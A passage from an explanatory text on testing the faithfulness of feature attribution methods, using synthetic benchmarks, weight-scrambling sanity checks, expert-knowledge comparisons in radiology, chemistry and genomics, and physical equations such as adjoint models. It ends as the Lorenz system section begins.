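Sensitivity-N works much like faithfulness correlation. All three tests became less accurate when the network reacted to unfamiliar colours, and the insertion ranking no longer correlated with the correct one. This supports Picard and colleagues' suspicion about insertion, whose stable rankings came mostly from images far from the training distribution. The correlations are rough because there were so few methods to rank.

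### Generating the data from a rule

A third approach fixes the process that generates the data and then trains an ordinary model. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, released a library for this called XAI-Bench. The user chooses how the features vary together and which formula produces the labels. This makes it possible to calculate the model's exact expected output when some features are hidden, which can only be estimated for real data, although it doesn't reveal how the trained model works. Exact Shapley values follow from these expected outputs, and a method's score is the correlation between its attributions and those values.

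The following results are for a neural network trained on a sum of nonlinear functions, in which each pair of features had a correlation of 0.5. SHAPR estimates Shapley values by conditioning on the known features. MAPLE fits local linear models, and L2X selects the features that share the most information with the output.

| Method | Correlation with exact Shapley values | Infidelity (low is good) |
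|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.93 | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.81 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.71 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.53 | 0.019 |
| L2X | −0.01 | 0.025 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.114 |

L2X had the second-best infidelity of these methods, but its scores were no closer to the exact Shapley values than random numbers were. SHAPR came closest to the exact values, partly because they are also defined by conditioning. The library also offers a version of the exact values defined by substitution.

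Correlation between features was the main cause of low scores. On data from a linear formula, most methods scored above 0.9 on a perturbation measure when the features were independent. As their correlation approached 1, LIME's score fell by as much as 90%.

Liu and colleagues also generated artificial wines whose 11 features varied together as in a real wine dataset, and took each quality rating from the most similar real wines. For a decision tree trained on this data, SHAPR's correlation with the exact Shapley values was 0.95, but its ROAR result was 0.55, worse than the 0.70 for random scores. The checks can therefore disagree even with full knowledge of the data. Climate scientists have built synthetic benchmarks on the same principle.

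In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) used grammars as their rules. In their simplest language, a string is correct if its first two symbols match, as in "aabcb", and changing either one makes it incorrect. They trained a small LSTM until it classified every string correctly. Because the rule concerns a pair of symbols, they tested methods that score pairs instead of single features. They scored each method by how highly it ranked a symbol's correct partner among all the symbols in the string, scaled so that 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance.

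The scores depended heavily on what replaced the removed symbols. The Shapley interaction index, which extends Shapley values to pairs, scored 0.70 with zeros and 1.00 with symbols from other strings. Archipelago, which keeps only the pair and replaces everything else, scored 0.24 with replacements from correct strings and 1.00 with replacements from incorrect ones. This makes sense because inserting a matching pair repairs an incorrect string but changes nothing in one that is already correct.

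In a second language, correct strings consist of properly nested round and square brackets. The interaction index scored 0.56 when removed brackets were replaced with zeros and 1.00 when each was replaced with a bracket of the other type. The correct answer is less certain here because a network must also keep track of the brackets between an outer pair to match that pair, so a strong interaction with an inner bracket isn't necessarily false.

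### A useful feature that is unrelated to the target

Sometimes people disagree about the correct attribution even when they know both the data and the model completely. Suppose one microphone records a signal $z$ plus a hum $d$, and a second records only the hum:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The task is to recover the signal $z$. The signal and the hum are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ is always right. With $x_1$ alone, a reading of 2 or −2 determines $z$ but a reading of 0 does not, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. With $x_2$ alone, it is 50%. The second microphone is a suppressor variable, meaning that it is unrelated to the target but helps the model remove noise from another feature.

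| Signal and hum | $(x_1, x_2)$ | Output | Gradient | Shapley, substitution | Shapley, conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z = 1$, $d = 1$ | (2, 1) | 1 | (1, −1) | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |
| $z = 1$, $d = -1$ | (0, −1) | 1 | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |

In the second case, Shapley values with substitution assign all the importance to the microphone that never records the signal. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general version, in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor. If the noise has a correlation of 0.8 and is three times as strong in $x_1$ as in $x_2$, the suppressor's weight in the best model is 2.4 times that of the informative feature, so someone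 who looked only at the top feature would see the suppressor and miss the informative feature.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard this credit as an error for most purposes people have in mind. They propose a necessary condition, the statistical association property, under which a feature may receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the target. In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease. A hiring model may likewise use a protected attribute only to remove its influence from another feature, so a high score for that attribute doesn't show whether the model is discriminating.

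Perturbation and retraining tests don't detect the problem. Replacing $x_2$ with its average lowers the fixed model's accuracy from 100% to 75%, and a new model trained without $x_2$ also reaches only 75%. Both tests therefore support an attribution that credits $x_2$. The twelve uninformative features in the artificial data Hooker and colleagues used for ROAR were also suppressors.

An explanation that gives $x_2$ no credit would misdescribe the function $x_1 - x_2$. Predictions get worse if the second microphone breaks, and an engineer deciding which equipment to maintain needs to know that. Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "changing $x_2$". If the hum in the room gets louder by 1, both readings rise by 1 and the output stays the same, but editing only the second reading changes the output. Haufe and colleagues mean the first kind of change when they question whether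 the model "uses" the feature, while most attribution methods measure the second.

Conditioning doesn't meet the association property here, although *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends it for describing the data. In the second row of the table, $x_2$ still gets half the credit, because the hum is informative once the first reading is known. Pattern does meet the property. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

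The property has a serious weakness, because features can be informative only in combination. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes this objection to measures that are computed one feature at a time. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two genes is active, and each gene is active half the time. Neither gene alone is associated with the disease, so under this property neither can receive credit, although together they determine whether the disease occurs. Haufe and colleagues mention complex genetic interactions among the things people hope explanations will discover. Their property is a good warning against reading a score as evidence of association, but it is too strict as a general condition for a correct explanation.

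Suppressors also complicate the test with planted features. To tell whether part of a photograph has been brightened, a network can compare that part with the rest. The rest contains no information about the random label, but the comparison makes the brightening easier to detect. Some credit outside the brightened part may therefore correctly reflect how the network works, even though the test counts it as an error.

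### Scrambling the weights

Researchers can also test an attribution method on a network that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replace a trained network's weights with random ones and compare the explanations before and after. They randomize all the weights at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the output layer down. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. In a second check, they train a network on shuffled labels and compare its explanations with those of a normally trained one.

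The check is useful because it rejects maps that may look like good explanations but don't depend on the network, such as the outlines from an edge filter. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were also independent of the network's weights and training data. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified do respond to scrambling. For Integrated Gradients on an image classifier, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

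The check can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't show that a method is good. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random-number generator would produce a completely different map after the weights were scrambled, so it would pass without explaining anything.

Yona and Greenfeld show in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that a failure can also be misleading, because the result depends on the pictures. If a photograph contains a single object on a plain background, maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight the object because nothing else is there. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. A good map should highlight a different object for each network. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation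 passed this version of the check, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

Binder and colleagues object to using the check to rank methods. Noisy maps score unfairly well because two noisy maps rarely look alike. Scrambling from the output layer down also leaves the lower layers intact at first. A channel in those layers that responded strongly to a dog's face still does, and it probably still has a large effect on the output through the random layers above it. A faithful explanation of the partly scrambled network should then still highlight the face.

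Hedström and colleagues proposed two fixes. One averages the explanations over several noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The other scrambles the whole network and measures whether the explanation becomes more complex, without comparing the maps pixel by pixel. The second assumes that explanations of a trained network are more orderly than those of a random one. This assumption is plausible for photographs but less obviously true for a table with ten columns.

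### From constructed tasks to real models

Jumelet and Zuidema tested whether success on an artificial language predicts success on a real one. They further trained RoBERTa, a language model, to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They then applied their methods to it and checked whether each word interacted most strongly with its parent in the sentence's grammatical tree.

| Method | Replacement for removed symbols or words | Brackets | RoBERTa |
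|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | Zeros | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Group ablation | Drawn from the training strings or a text corpus | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Shapley interaction index | Zeros | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Shapley interaction index | Drawn from the training strings or a text corpus | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Group ablation removes both members of a pair and records the change in output. Drawing replacements from real strings worked clearly better for brackets, but using zeros worked better for RoBERTa. A researcher who chose a setting based on the bracket results would have scored at chance level on RoBERTa. Jumelet and Zuidema note that the difference could also arise because RoBERTa relies less on grammatical trees than they assumed. The correct answer is known only for the brackets, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

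One of the most demanding recent tests stays closer to real applications. In a well-known case from 2019, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers concluded that the classifier relied on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether the method would have highlighted the watermark anyway. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three datasets. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each had one, and in the third, none did. They trained 25 networks on each dataset. The table gives the probability that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture:

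| Training data | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermarks on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first group of networks used the watermark as a clue, since their performance fell when it stopped being informative. An attribution method that can detect such a shortcut should give the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the others. Five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, did not. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while its role as a clue during training explained at most 3%. Their attribution maps also resembled the output of an edge filter.

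This is strong evidence against using a highlighted watermark to diagnose a shortcut, but weaker evidence that the maps are wrong about the networks. The performance of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when watermarks appeared, so the watermark affected their outputs and should receive some attribution. Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the attribution scores, which might have helped distinguish the networks. A result of 0.90 is modest for telling cats from dogs, and stronger networks may behave differently.

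Constructed tests are most informative when they resemble the intended application. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining the real model, in which developers plant a known feature in their own data, train a model that must use it, and check that their chosen method finds it. Clark and colleagues' result suggests also training a control model on pictures in which the same feature appears but carries no information about the label. If the explanations look the same for both models, the method can't show whether the real model relies on such a feature.

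## Comparing explanations with expert knowledge

Outside constructed tests, expert knowledge is often the closest thing to a known answer. Radiologists can outline a tumour on a scan, chemists can name the groups of atoms that let a drug bind to a protein, and geneticists keep lists of genes linked to a disease. When an attribution picks out the same features, researchers often present the match as validation. The comparison measures plausibility directly but is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because a model can reach the right answer in a way that no expert would.

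### Measuring a match and allowing for chance

For images, experts usually outline the relevant region, $E$. The tester keeps the pixels that score above some threshold, which gives a second region, $H$, and computes the intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap E|}{|H \cup E|}$$

IoU runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions, and it is low whenever the two regions differ greatly in size. If a tumour covers 10% of the image and the map marks 30%, the IoU is at most 1/3, even if the map covers the whole tumour. The hit rate, a less demanding measure, is the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the outline.

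For molecules, a tester can check whether the atoms in a known chemical group score higher than the other atoms. The attribution AUC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen atom from the group scores higher than a randomly chosen atom outside it, so random scores would give 0.5 on average. For DNA, the reference is often a motif, a short pattern of bases that a particular protein binds to. For tabular data, testers usually count how many known risk factors or genes appear among the k highest-ranked features.

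A count means little without its chance level. Suppose a model uses 1,000 genes, 10 of which have a known link to the disease. A random top 20 contains $20 \times 10/1000 = 0.2$ of them on average. The probability of finding exactly $x$ known genes is

$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{10}{x}\binom{990}{20 - x}}{\binom{1000}{20}}$$

| Known genes in a random top 20 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% |
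| 1 | 16.8% |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 3 or more | 0.075% |

About one random ranking in 1,300 would therefore have three or more known genes in its top 20. However, a ranking can beat a random one without containing any information about the disease. For example, the attribution method might tend to rank the 200 most active genes highest, and 8 of the 10 known genes might be among them because active genes are easier to study. A random top 20 from those 200 would contain three or more known genes 3.5% of the time, 46 times as often as a random top 20 from all the genes. A fairer comparison would draw random genes with similar activity levels, or run the same attribution method on a model trained with shuffled labels.

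Images have the same problem. The heart is in nearly the same place on every chest X-ray, so a map that marks its usual position for every patient could do well on enlarged hearts. Comparing each patient's map with another patient's outline would reveal this.

### Two claims in one test

A match between an explanation and expert knowledge is evidence both that the model learned the accepted mechanism and that the explanation shows it correctly. A mismatch can mean that the explanation is wrong, the model is using a shortcut, or the experts' knowledge is incomplete.

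Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) illustrate the first two possibilities in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They imagine two equally accurate models, one that looks at the disease and one that relies on confounders, and two attribution methods, one good and one bad. Three of the four combinations of model and method can produce a poor match with experts. In their "nightmare scenario", a developer rejects a sound model because of a bad map.

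We can use made-up numbers to illustrate how much we learn from one comparison. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being sound and the explanation, independently, has a 60% chance of being faithful. A faithful explanation matches the experts 90% of the time if the model is sound and 5% if it uses a shortcut. An unfaithful explanation matches them 20% of the time in both cases.

| Model | Explanation | Before the comparison | After a match | After a mismatch |
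|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Faithful | 42% | 81% | 8% |
| Sound | Unfaithful | 28% | 12% | 42% |
| Shortcut | Faithful | 18% | 2% | 32% |
| Shortcut | Unfaithful | 12% | 5% | 18% |

A match with expert knowledge raises the probability that the explanation is faithful from 60% to 83%. A mismatch lowers it to 40% and leaves the probability that the model is sound at about 50%, so the developer knows that something is wrong but can't tell whether the fault is in the explanation, the model or both.

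The result depends heavily on how likely an unfaithful explanation is to match the experts' region. If that region is "the lungs", which fill much of a chest X-ray, an unfaithful map might match 80% of the time. A match then lowers the probability that the explanation is faithful from 60% to 55%, because most unfaithful maps would match, while faithful maps of models that rely on shortcuts would not.

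Further evidence can separate the combinations:

| Situation | Usual result of the comparison | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model, faithful explanation | Match | Editing the matched features changes the output in the way the explanation implies |
| Sound model, unfaithful explanation | Mismatch | Editing the highlighted features hardly changes the output, but editing the experts' features does |
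| Shortcut, faithful explanation | Mismatch | Editing the highlighted features changes the output, and accuracy falls on data where the shortcut is uninformative |
| Shortcut, unfaithful explanation | Either | Editing the experts' features hardly changes the output, whatever the explanation highlights |
| Real mechanism that experts don't know, faithful explanation | Mismatch | Editing the highlighted features changes the output, accuracy holds on new data, and an experiment on the real system confirms the effect |

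These edits are perturbation tests, so the earlier warnings about off-distribution inputs and redundant features also apply to them. The last two kinds of mismatch in the table are especially easy to confuse, because a shortcut can also keep predicting well on new data if hospitals share the same practices. Only an experiment on the real system, or a good argument that the feature can't be a cause, can distinguish a discovery from a widespread artefact.

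### Radiologists and heat maps

Saporta and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, on a test set of 668 images from 500 patients. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark for the methods. The networks were trained only on labels for whole images.

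Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network generally did best. Its IoU was still 26.6% lower than the human score on average (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (15.0% to 43.2%). The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the IoU was 76.2% lower. But on two findings, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference better than the second group of radiologists did. One was consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, where its IoU was 56.1% higher.

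The reference is therefore uncertain too. Even for enlarged hearts, where the two groups of radiologists agreed best, their mean IoU was only 0.72. Saporta and colleagues also note that radiologists diagnose some conditions partly from what is missing, such as the normal lung texture near the edge of the chest in a collapsed lung. A model may use such evidence outside the areas that the radiologists outlined.

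The results for tubes, pacemakers and other devices show how hard a mismatch is to interpret. The network recognised them well, with an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.163 and its hit rate 0.357. The network may have relied on something that accompanies the devices, but Grad-CAM's coarse grid may also be responsible. Saporta and colleagues give the grid as 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, each cell covers about 143 by 143 pixels, which is too coarse to trace a thin tube even if the network relies on nothing else. The coarse grid would explain the low IoU better than the low hit rate.

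The study rightly concludes that doctors and developers shouldn't use these maps to judge whether a model relies on the right part of an image, but it doesn't show that the maps misreport the networks. The network's confidence offers some guidance, since the maps overlapped better with the outlines when its confidence in a prediction was higher, but the rank correlation over all findings was only 0.285.

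Medical papers from 2026 still use this comparison, and some report much better results. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with radiologists' outlines of lesions on 912 CT images and reports a mean IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91. It also says that the map missed lesions or didn't highlight them enough in only three to five cases. If every image contained a lesion, a hit rate of 0.91 means that the map's highest point fell outside the lesion in about 82 images. The two counts give very different impressions, but both can be correct because a map can cover a lesion and still peak outside it.

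In the same study, the radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw the heat maps. They had first read every scan without the maps, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the scans a second time.

In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians rated 100 chest X-ray heat maps. They judged that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, and gave an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. As with the 80% in the made-up example, the large size of the region makes a high percentage easy to reach. The review also included only images that the model had classified correctly, although shortcuts are most likely to be visible when the model is wrong. Even so, the clinicians saw signs of attention to artefacts in 9% of the maps.

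### COVID-19 models and the letters on X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays, many taken from figures in scientific papers, while the negative images came from 112,120 X-rays at a single American hospital. A network could therefore predict the label from any systematic difference between the two sources.

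The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then applied Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and used the COVID-negative training images as the baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, arrows that authors had drawn on figures, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

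A doctor would find these maps implausible, but that alone doesn't show that the networks used a shortcut. In the experiment with cats and dogs described earlier, attribution methods highlighted a watermark whether or not the network had learned to use it. DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited the X-rays. In one test they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, and in another they moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images. For comparison, they made 1,000 random changes with patches of the same size.

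| Edit | Change in log-odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Marker from the negative image on the positive one | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Marker from the positive image on the negative one | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners of a negative image | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

The last column follows from their p-values. A change of 13.85 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about a million, so one letter greatly changed the prediction.

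The control isn't perfect, because a side marker is a bright letter and most random patches are not. Swapping markers between two images from the same source would have shown how much the brightness matters. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Simpler networks lost as much performance on the new images, and the loss remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

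The comparison works in this case because it relies on the expert knowledge least likely to be wrong. Radiologists in 2020 may not have known every sign of COVID-19 on an X-ray, but they knew that the letter "R" was not a sign of the disease. An attribution that highlighted an unfamiliar patch of lung would have been much harder to interpret.

The explanations also suggested that the models might be using cues that accuracy on new data could not have revealed. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. If either is related to the diagnosis in both collections, a model can use it and still pass a test at a new hospital.

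*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) found similar patterns. Maps for correct positive predictions highlighted the lower lungs, but also monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model can recognise the condition by the drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) tested for this with data instead of maps, and performance fell when X-rays with drains were excluded. A reader might accept a map that highlights a drain, because drains are related to the diagnosis, but they can't help to find patients who haven't been treated yet.

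### Accurate models that learned the wrong chemistry

McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, wanted to know whether a network that predicts binding can reveal why a molecule binds. They made up 16 binding rules from ten chemical groups, such as "fluoride and carbonyl", and labelled real molecules according to each rule. The labels were therefore free of measurement error, but they didn't describe binding to any real protein. McCloskey and colleagues trained two kinds of network and explained them with Integrated Gradients. These are some of the results for one of them, a graph convolution network:

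| Rule | Model AUC | Attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 0.89 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The model AUC is the probability that a molecule satisfying the rule gets a higher prediction than one that doesn't. It was at least 0.992 for every rule. The attribution AUC was at least 0.97 for the four rules with a single chemical group, but below 0.8 for seven of the other twelve.

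As with the X-rays, the low scores could come from the networks or from Integrated Gradients. McCloskey and colleagues looked for molecules in which the attribution fell on the wrong atoms and made small changes around those atoms. One molecule satisfied the amine, ether and phenyl rule, and the network gave it a binding probability of 0.97. When they inserted one carbon between the amine and some wrongly highlighted atoms, the molecule still satisfied the rule, but the prediction fell to 0.20. They found at least one such failure for every rule without a high attribution AUC, so in these cases the network had learned something other than the rule.

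This is good evidence against the networks but somewhat weaker evidence for Integrated Gradients. McCloskey and colleagues see the successful changes as confirmation that the attributions were faithful, but they don't report how often an equally long search among low-scoring atoms would have fooled the network. Their study lacks a control like DeGrave and colleagues' random patches.

They then applied the idea to molecules from a dataset for ADRB2, a real protein. They hypothesized that molecules bind if they contain a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged amine. They labelled 934 molecules positive and 14,290 negative by this rule, again without using measured binding. The network's AUC was 1.0, but the attribution AUC was 0.11, far below chance.

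The attributions consistently highlighted only the charged amine, which would explain the low attribution AUC. The rule covers nine atoms, not counting hydrogen. If the nitrogen ranks above every other atom and the rule's other eight atoms rank below every atom outside the rule, the AUC is 1/9, or 0.11. The network seems to have learned that the amine nearly always identified the positive molecules in this dataset. When McCloskey and colleagues altered a molecule so that it broke the rule, the prediction fell only from 0.999 to 0.995.

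Researchers can use the same procedure before they interpret a model of real binding. They write down the suspected mechanism as a rule, relabel their own molecules with it, and check whether a network trained on those labels learns the rule. If it doesn't, their data probably can't reveal the mechanism even if the hypothesis is true.

*Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (Sundar and Colwell, 2020), a follow-up with another type of model, also found that accurate models may not learn the correct rule. Adding inactive molecules with the same fragments as the active ones made the attributions miss fewer relevant fragments. When the attributions wrongly credited a fragment, the cause was usually a correlation between fragments in the data.

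### Motifs and edited DNA

In genomics, unlike in radiology, researchers can test an explanation by editing DNA and measuring the effect in a living cell. BPNet, a model that Avsec and colleagues introduced in 2021, predicts from the DNA sequence alone where certain proteins bind. They trained it on binding data for four proteins that help keep mouse stem cells unspecialised, used attribution to score each base, and grouped the high-scoring stretches into motifs.

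Researchers usually compare an explanation with expert knowledge by checking whether it recovers a known motif. Avsec and colleagues also derived predictions about how the proteins that bind to motifs work together, for example that one protein may help another to bind without getting the same help in return. They then used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to change bases in motifs, and report that the measurements supported the predicted direction. This is more convincing than recovering a known motif, because the experiment could have contradicted the prediction even if the explanation agreed with existing knowledge.

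But a successful edit mainly confirms the model, because running BPNet on the edited sequence would have given the same prediction without any attribution. The attribution helped the researchers find a promising motif among thousands of bases. To test the scores themselves, researchers need sites that look alike to an expert but have different scores.

*Distinctive DNA sequence features define epigenetic longevity of inflammatory memory* (2026) applies feature attribution to a model of how open the DNA is, and ranks the copies of a motif for the protein complex AP1 by their attribution scores. It then compares DNA regions whose copies are all in the top tenth with regions whose copies all fall between the 10th and 20th percentiles. The comparison uses separate experiments, which include cells with a construct to block AP1. If the scores are right, blocking AP1 should affect the first group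 more. Both groups contain the motif, so recognising it isn't enough to predict this difference.

Researchers can test many more sequence edits in a model than in cells. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* (2026) inserted 138 pairs of motifs into background sequences for models of 189 cell types. In another test, it disabled 1,000 copies of selected motifs by replacing each base with the one that had the most neutral DeepLIFT score. These tests show how the models respond, but cells may respond differently. The second test is also less independent of the DeepLIFT scores because they were used to choose the replacements.

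Models in genomics also learn shortcuts. Laboratories find open DNA with an enzyme that cuts it where it is accessible, but the enzyme cuts some sequences more readily than others. *ChromBPNet* (2025) shows a site where the uncorrected scores highlighted this cutting bias. A second network learned the bias so that the main model could account for it, and the corrected scores highlighted the motifs of two proteins, CTCF and ZBTB7A. The uncorrected scores looked biologically wrong, but they were probably a fair description of a model that had learned the enzyme's bias.

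### Choosing the explanation that looks right

All these comparisons lose much of their value if researchers try several explanations and report the one that experts like. They can vary the attribution method, the baseline, the value of k, the example images, and the list of known genes. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, warn that different methods can lead to different scientific conclusions. Some participants in the online study by Krishna and colleagues chose whichever explanation fitted their intuition.

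In the gene example, a random top 20 contains two or more known genes 1.6% of the time. If a researcher tries six unrelated rankings and reports the best, the chance rises to 9%, and with 20 combinations of methods and settings it rises to 27%. Related methods give similar rankings, which makes the increase smaller, but few papers contain enough detail for a reader to correct for it.

Choosing the reference after seeing the explanation is worse, because even a random ranking can then appear to match expert knowledge. If a literature search can link 400 of the 1,000 genes to the disease in some way, a random top 20 will contain eight "known" genes on average, and a researcher can write a convincing paragraph about each.

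Choosing the map that best matches expert knowledge can also hide a shortcut that the explanation should reveal. Suppose a network relies on the side marker on a chest X-ray, and five faithful maps highlight the marker while one unfaithful map highlights the lungs. A researcher who goes by the medical literature will publish the unfaithful map. This can happen without dishonesty, because people naturally suspect a software error when a map looks absurd and stop looking for errors when it looks right.

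*JASPAR 2026*, a new edition of a public database of binding motifs, trained BPNet models on human data and extracted motifs with DeepLIFT and a clustering program. Its quality checks require support from independent laboratory evidence, and the result is 353 patterns for 240 proteins. This is a good way to build a reliable database, but the match between those patterns and the laboratory evidence doesn't prove that DeepLIFT works, because the checks required that match.

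It is best to decide on the reference, the attribution method, its settings and the measure of agreement before looking at any explanation. A researcher comparing several methods can report all of them, or choose one by a test that doesn't involve the experts' answer. Bommer and colleagues do something like this for climate models, scoring each method on properties such as faithfulness and robustness relative to a random explanation. When experts rate maps by eye, researchers can check how generous the ratings are by mixing in maps from an untrained network or another patient, without telling the experts which is which.

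Testing a new prediction offers the most protection, because nobody can fit an explanation to a result that doesn't exist yet. These tests are expensive, and in medicine they are often impossible. Researchers can check an explanation by editing a motif in a stem cell, but they can't give a patient a tumour to see whether the heat map changes.

### When expert agreement is useful evidence

Zhou and colleagues argue that when an explanation agrees with expert knowledge, this supports only the claim that the explanation is plausible. They cite a study that compared a cancer model's attributions with scientific knowledge, and point out that an accurate model may rely on signals outside that knowledge. They also question preferring SmoothGrad to plain gradients because its maps are cleaner, since nobody has shown that a correct map should be clean.

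Agreement with expert knowledge can't prove that an explanation is faithful, but it can still be evidence. As in the made-up example, the strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely a match is if the explanation is faithful than if it isn't.

A match with expert knowledge is stronger evidence when that knowledge is detailed, because the match is less likely to occur by chance. If the bases are random, an exact match with a particular ten-base motif has a probability of $1/4^{10}$, or about one in a million. Accidental matches are more common in practice, because real motifs vary somewhat and a database contains many of them, but they are still much rarer than heat maps that overlap the lungs by chance. The motif may also be frequent in the training sequences, in which case even a poor attribution method would find it. Applying the method to a second model, trained on the same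 sequences with shuffled labels, would test for this.

A comparison with expert knowledge is also more informative when that knowledge predicts different results for different models. *Using a comprehensive atlas and predictive models to reveal the complexity* (2024) explained two models of open DNA in the human brain, one for neurons and one for glia, the brain's supporting cells. The researchers also had labels for regions that are active in only one of these cell types, which were not used to train the models. Important sites that only one model identified were more common in the regions specific to that model's cell type. An attribution method that highlighted the same conspicuous sequences for every model could not have produced this pattern. The labels may reflect much the same biology as the training data, so the result doesn't prove that each score is right, but it shows that the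 explanations changed with the model in the way biologists would expect.

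## Comparing explanations with known physical equations

Experts can usually say which features should matter, and sometimes in which direction, but rarely by how much. For some physical systems, scientists can use the governing equations to calculate how much each input affects the outcome, then compare a neural network's explanation with the result. The best-developed tools for this come from weather forecasting, because forecasters calculated such sensitivities long before they had neural networks.

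### Tangent-linear and adjoint models

A weather model takes the present state of the atmosphere, $x_0$, and computes a later state, $x_t = \mathcal{M}(x_0)$. To find the effect of a small change in the present state, a forecaster could run the model twice and subtract. A tangent-linear model computes the effect directly, by replacing each step of the model with its slope at the current state:

$$\delta x_t = \mathbf{M}\,\delta x_0$$

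The matrix $\mathbf{M}$ is the Jacobian. Each entry is the change in one output per unit change in one input. According to Chrust's *TL & AD Models for 4D-Var*, a tangent-linear run takes about 1.5 times as much computation as an ordinary run.

Forecasters often care about a single number $J$, such as the rainfall over a city, and want to know which of a million inputs affect it. The tangent-linear model would need a separate run for each input. An adjoint model works backwards from $J$ with the transpose of the same matrix and gets all the answers in one run:

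$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_0} = \mathbf{M}^{T}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_t}$$

The adjoint of a physical model and the gradient of a neural network come from the same calculation. Both measure how small changes in a model's inputs affect its output, so a tester can compare them number by number. Because they describe only small changes, they become less useful for large changes and long forecasts.

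### Three references for the Lorenz system

Higgs and colleagues tested attribution methods on a system whose equations are completely known. Edward Lorenz published it in 1963 as a drastically simplified model of convection, and it has three variables:

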